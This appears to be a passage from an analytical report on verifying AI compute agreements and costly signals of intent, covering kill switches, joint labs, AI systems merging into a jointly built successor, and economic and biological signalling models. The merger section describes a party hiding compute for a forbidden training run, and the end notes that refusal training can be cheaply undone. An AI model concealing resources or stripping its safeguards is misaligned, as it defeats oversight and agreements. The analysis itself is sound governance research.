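Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, proposes something similar for the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal in which each country would control kill switches for computing that its rival built after the deal. If the deal collapsed, those machines would be destroyed. This would give a weaker country real leverage, but the rival could also use its switch first, or by accident, so the chance of attack in the acceptance condition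 has to include those risks.

### Switching machines off or sharing them

A state can often avoid filler by switching machines off. In the example, it could move its declared work onto 6,000 chips and unplug the other 4,000. It would lose the same $6 million of work but save the electricity. It could also restart the chips in an emergency, and the verifier would see this on a power meter. The verifier would need to check that the unplugged chips stayed off and that no other chips existed.

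The 6,000 running chips would still have some spare capacity, because a chatbot has quiet hours and leaves matrix units partly idle even when busy. The verifier could use filler tasks only for those gaps, because neither side has much reason to fill a chip that it could unplug instead.

The December 2025 research note suggested a jointly staffed data centre in Greenland. Its chips could do useful work, and little about the agreed model would be secret from either side. But both countries would have to trust the building's guards and its host. China might not consider Greenland neutral, since it belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member. Either country might also try to seize the site in a crisis. And the arrangement covers only the chips inside, so each side would still have to check the chips the other kept at home.

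A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI goes further and proposes that the United States and China jointly run the best AI research laboratory in the world. It argues that disarmament is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because a state that builds fewer missiles frees resources for civilian use, while one that gives up AI computing loses civilian benefits as well as military ones. That civilian loss makes C large in the acceptance condition. A shared laboratory keeps the civilian benefits, but it removes the motive for secret work only if neither country thinks it could do better alone.

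### Building a successor together

The most radical alternative is for the two parties to replace themselves. In Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, the starting point is that two companies can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trading involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, while a merged company has to make its managers and staff serve its owners' interests. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought that merging might suit AI systems better because they could build a new system with goals they had agreed on. Later discussions called the method *secure joint construction*:

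1. The two systems agree on a design for a successor, which might pursue a weighted average of their goals.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch.
3. They transfer all their resources to it.
4. They shut down.

The second step appeals to a verifier because, in Dai's view, it is much easier to check a new machine during construction than to prove what an existing one is running. Neither party needs to understand the other's code, because only the successor will act.

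The parties may find it hard to agree on the successor's design. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) points out that two rational systems may be unwilling to merge into one that is itself rational in the standard sense. Suppose the resources can serve only one of two goals, and neither party will accept less than a fair coin toss. A successor that maximises a weighted average of the goals has no reason to toss the coin, because it can do at least as well by choosing the goal with the greater weight. The parties can avoid this problem by tossing the coin before they build the successor and using the result to set its weights.

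Outside obligations can also prevent a merger. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* notes that an AI system designed to let humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that isn't. A government has similar obligations to its citizens, so it can't hand over its army and dissolve itself. A joint laboratory is probably the closest states can come to merging.

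A simple model of joint construction shows what the third step assumes. Each player sends a program to a trusted builder, which makes one machine for each different program it receives. The players then decide whether to hand over their resources. In equilibrium, they all submit the same program, which cooperates if everybody has handed over their resources and defects otherwise. The machine must therefore be able to detect whether anybody has kept something back. The model assumes it can, by giving each player a single, visible stock of resources.

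Real parties could hide some of their machines. Suppose two parties each own 100 units of computing and one secretly keeps 13. Their joint successor receives 187 units and still gives both parties' goals equal weight, so the party that cheated has its full share of influence and a private reserve. In Kenny's thread, one participant worried that a party might secretly build a second successor or fail to shut down. Another replied that the original systems wouldn't need to shut down, because the joint successor would outcompete them. That is plausible if the parties have handed over nearly everything, but 13 hidden units may be enough for a forbidden training run. Each party would still have to count the other's machines and find out what they were running before handing over its own.

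## Running a costly program as a signal of intent

A party may also voluntarily fill its own machines with a program, even a useless one, to persuade others that it can be trusted. It hopes they will reason that a dishonest party would not have given up so much computing time. Economists and biologists have studied such *costly signals* since the 1970s, and their models show when this reasoning is sound.

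### Education as a signal

The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can't tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. A good worker produces 2 units and a poor one produces 1. Education doesn't make workers more productive in this example, but a unit of education costs a poor worker 1, in money and effort, and a good worker only ½.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises anyone's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y*, so less productive workers don't qualify if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive worker half as much, so more productive workers qualify if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and experience confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive. If education cost both groups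 the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Signalling can leave all the workers worse off. If a fifth are poor workers and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.8. If the employer pays more only to workers with an education level of 1.9, good workers earn 2 but spend 0.95 on education, which leaves them 1.05, and poor workers get 1.

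*Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) describes a similar game in which signalling helps. The employer gains 2 by hiring a smart student and loses 2 by hiring a daft one. If fewer than half the students are smart and nobody can signal, the employer hires no one. Being hired is worth 2 to any student, but college costs smart students 1 and daft students 3. Only the smart students attend, so the employer can safely hire those who did. A costly program is more likely to be worthwhile in a case like this, where the verifier would otherwise refuse any deal.

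### Handicaps in animals

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a handicap that shows the male's quality, because a weak male would find it harder to survive with one. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Each male has a quality q that females can't see. He chooses a level of advertising, a, from which females infer a quality p. His fitness, w, falls as he advertises more and rises as females think better of him. For the signal to be honest and stable, this ratio must be lower for males of higher quality:

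−(∂w/∂a) / (∂w/∂p)

The numerator is what a male loses by advertising slightly more, and the denominator is what he gains from being assessed as slightly better. So a better male must lose less from advertising, relative to what he gains, than a worse male does.

One of Grafen's examples is an antelope that leaps high into the air while fleeing a lion. Leaping slows its escape, which is more dangerous for a slow antelope than for a fast one, so the lion can take high leaps as a sign that the chase would fail. Grafen presented this explanation as coherent but not established. He also allowed for cheats, animals that happen to lose unusually little by signalling, given their quality. A few cheats make the signal less informative, but too many would make it useless.

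*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) rejects the idea that waste keeps signals honest, and argues that Grafen's model never supported it. It also argues that the costs honest signallers actually bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty, which can also come from differences in what signallers gain. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) argues that the potential cost of cheating maintains honesty. If this is right, an honest party with idle machines could send a convincing signal while giving up almost nothing, as long as a cheater would have to interrupt something valuable to copy it.

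Grafen distinguishes signals from direct tests of quality, such as a race between athletes. Such a test doesn't have to be costly, because a slow runner can't fake a fast time. A zero-knowledge proof is also a direct test, so it is convincing even if it took the prover little effort. Nobody has a comparable test for intentions, so a party might use a costly signal instead.

### How many hours separate an honest party from a cheater

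Suppose running the program costs an honest party c_h an hour and a cheater c_d. Being trusted is worth V_h to the honest party and V_d to the cheater. The honest party will run the program for t hours if the total cost, t × c_h, is no more than V_h. The cheater won't if t × c_d is at least V_d. So t hours separate the two if:

V_d / c_d ≤ t ≤ V_h / c_h

If trust is worth 100 to both parties, and each hour of running the program costs the honest party 2 and the cheater 5, the cheater gives up at 20 hours and the honest party at 50. Any running time t from 20 to 50 hours therefore distinguishes the two. The honest party would prefer 20 hours, which costs it 40, to 50 hours, which costs it the full 100 it gains.

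If trust is worth 300 to the cheater, it will run the program for up to 60 hours. The honest party will stop at 50, so no t works. The cheater still pays two and a half times as much per hour, but it gains three times as much. For any t to work, the program must cost the cheater more *relative to its gain*:

c_d / V_d ≥ c_h / V_h

Spence's example meets this condition, because the gain is the same for both groups and education costs low-productivity workers twice as much. In the computing example, the signal fails once the cheater's gain exceeds 250, and the verifier cannot directly measure that gain.

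### Who loses more by giving up an hour

Running the program sets a cheater back more than an honest party if the cheater needs the same machines for a secret project with a deadline. Every hour spent on the program delays that project, while an honest party might only postpone some routine work. But a cheater that plans to start its project after winning the verifier's trust has nothing to interrupt, so it loses no more than anyone else. A cheater with undeclared machines can run its project on those and the program on the declared ones.

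A rich party may be able to afford the waste. Running ten thousand chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour costs $480,000. A party with 10,000 chips would have to stop all its other work, but a party with 100,000 could give up the tenth it needs least, so the same run costs it less. Suppose each hour costs a small honest party 5 units and a large cheater 2, and being trusted is worth 100 units to each. The honest party will run the program for at most 20 hours and the cheater for up to 50. If the verifier requires 30 hours, it will trust the cheater and reject the honest party.

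The verifier could ask for a percentage of each party's machines instead of a fixed number. That would reduce larger parties' advantage, but only if the verifier could count every party's machines and rule out rented replacements.

### Burning resources in open networks

Running a resource-intensive program is better evidence of resources than of good intentions, and some open computer networks need only evidence of resources. Anyone can join such a network under any number of names, so one person can pose as thousands and outvote everybody else, which is called a *Sybil attack*. One defence is *resource burning*, which makes each account verifiably consume a resource, such as memory, human effort or the processing time needed for a hash puzzle. Running a thousand false accounts then takes a thousand times as much of that resource as running one.

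The defence relies on the attacker having limited resources, whatever anyone's motives are. As Gupta and colleagues explain, suitable methods can keep an attacker's share of the accounts roughly in proportion to its share of the resource. They can't keep out a malicious person who, like everybody else, uses enough of the resource to get one account. Many applications also need the attacker to control less than a third or a quarter of the resource, and puzzles can't help if it controls more.

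Honest users pay too. In May 2020 Bitcoin was using electricity at a rate of about 58 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as Bangladesh. Gupta and colleagues describe a method that makes the burden on honest users grow more slowly than the attacker's spending. If J is the rate at which honest users join and T is the rate at which the attacker spends, honest users together spend at a rate of about:

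J + √(T × J)

With 100 honest arrivals an hour and an attacker spending 10,000 units an hour, this comes to 1,100 units, ignoring constant factors. The result depends on the rate of honest arrivals not changing too abruptly. The attacker bears most of the cost because it uses so many names, whereas a signal of intent has to cost a dishonest party more even if it uses only one name.

Two governments in a negotiation already know who they are dealing with, so deliberately wasting computing time would mainly show each of them how much the other has. A state that ran a useless program on 100,000 chips for a week would show its rival that it owned that many chips and could spare them. That display of strength might not reassure the rival.

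The work can still be useful, however. Gupta and colleagues give the example of reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated visitors, in which people deciphered words that computers couldn't read in scanned books. A state could likewise give its computing time to public research. It would sacrifice just as much, provided that it gained nothing from the results itself.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

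*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements credible. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't keep their word, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking.

Wasted computing time is a sunk cost. The program occupies the machines while it runs, as a filler task does, but afterwards the party has the same machines, data and options as before. Erasing data or surrendering hardware is closer to tying hands, though it works by removing options rather than by threatening a penalty.

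Resources a party has already wasted can still reveal something about its plans. In another game that Gupta and colleagues describe, two friends want to have lunch together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 10 from eating together at their own preferred restaurant, 1 from eating together at the other and −1 from eating apart. If the first friend visibly burns 1 unit beforehand, that friend can no longer gain by going to the less preferred restaurant, so the second friend can infer where the first intends to go. In the same way, a party that wastes computing time to get an agreement probably expects to gain more from it than it has wasted, but this is also true of a party that plans to break the agreement.

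Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 100 to a cheater and breaking it is worth 300. The cheater runs the costly program for 45 hours and loses 225 by doing so. It can't recover that loss whatever it does next, so breaking the agreement is still worth 200 more than keeping it. Suppose instead that the cheater gives up hardware it needs to break the agreement, which reduces the value of breaking it to 60. It will then keep the agreement, even though its motives are the same.

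Surrendered hardware and erased data are stronger evidence of how a party will behave than wasted computing time is. The verifier doesn't have to guess the party's motives, and the loss also constrains a later government with different motives. Wasted computing time is evidence only of what the party intended at the time.

This holds only if the loss is real. A party that keeps a hidden copy loses nothing by erasing the original, and a party with hidden chips can use them to replace the ones it surrenders. The loss may also be temporary, since a party that erases a month of training can repeat it in a month on the same machines. Surrendering hardware also leaves a party weaker, so the risk of attack is a reason not to do it, just as it is a reason not to agree to have its machines filled.

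### Signals of restraint in AI policy

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use this theory to consider how the United States could assure its rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, a rival that fears the United States will soon have overwhelming power might attack before then.

They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to this purpose. A restrained United States and an aggressive one would both accept sunk costs to avoid an attack, but the aggressive one would gain more, because it would also get the chance to dominate its rivals. This makes V_d larger than V_h in the separation condition. If an hour of wasted computing costs both the same, no number of hours can separate them.

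Public promises are also less credible when so much is at stake. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what other governments think. A penalty that looks large today could be trivial once AI has made the country much richer. New leaders could take over, or the current leaders' aims could change as they gain power.

The other options that Patell and Guest discuss build on the work of the political scientist Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. *Installment costs* are ones a party pays later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are ones it pays at the start but can partly recover, depending on how it acts. A 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of all four for AI:

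| Kind of cost | When the party pays | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | at once, whatever it does later | building facilities to test AI systems |
| Tied hands | later, if it breaks its word | publicly promising to test AI models |
| Installment | later, whatever it does | accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | at once, with some of it recoverable | investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

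The cost of accounting for chips is probably the least informative thing about it. Accurate accounts would show the verifier how a party used its machines even if producing them cost nothing.

Patell and Guest think installment costs fail for the same reason sunk costs do. They find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it showed restraint. The assets would have to be worth more than what it could gain by breaking its word, and that gain could be enormous.

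It could also try to make domination impossible by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. That would reassure rivals completely if they were sure of it. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and rivals would also have to know that no secret system existed, which is another negative claim that a costly signal can't prove.

The prospects are better if rivals aren't sure that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because a signal may then need to reduce their suspicion only slightly. Suppose a rival sees a 25 per cent chance that a party is a cheater and would attack if the chance were 20 per cent or higher. Half of cheaters value trust at 200 and half at 300, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. A program that runs for 45 hours costs an honest party 90 and a cheater 225. Honest parties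 and the cheaters who value trust at 300 will run it, but the other cheaters won't. If the party runs the program, the chance that it is a cheater falls to about 14 per cent, so the rival doesn't attack.

There is little evidence about how people would respond to such signals. Quek reports experiments in which all four kinds of cost made a party more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the prospect of public disapproval can make reassurances credible. None of these experiments involved wasted computing time. The work by CSET and by Patell and Guest is mainly conceptual.

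Signals from AI companies are also easy to misread. CSET points out that a company's interests may differ from those of its home country, and that companies and governments may disagree about what is costly. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival might therefore take one company's restraint as government policy, or dismiss it because the government had promised nothing.

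The separation condition would be hard to apply if an AI system itself ran a costly program to show its intentions. The company that owns the machines pays for the computing, so the system loses nothing unless it had its own plans for those machines. The system's intentions may also change after it sends the signal. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. After such a change, the signal would be evidence only about the system as it was before.
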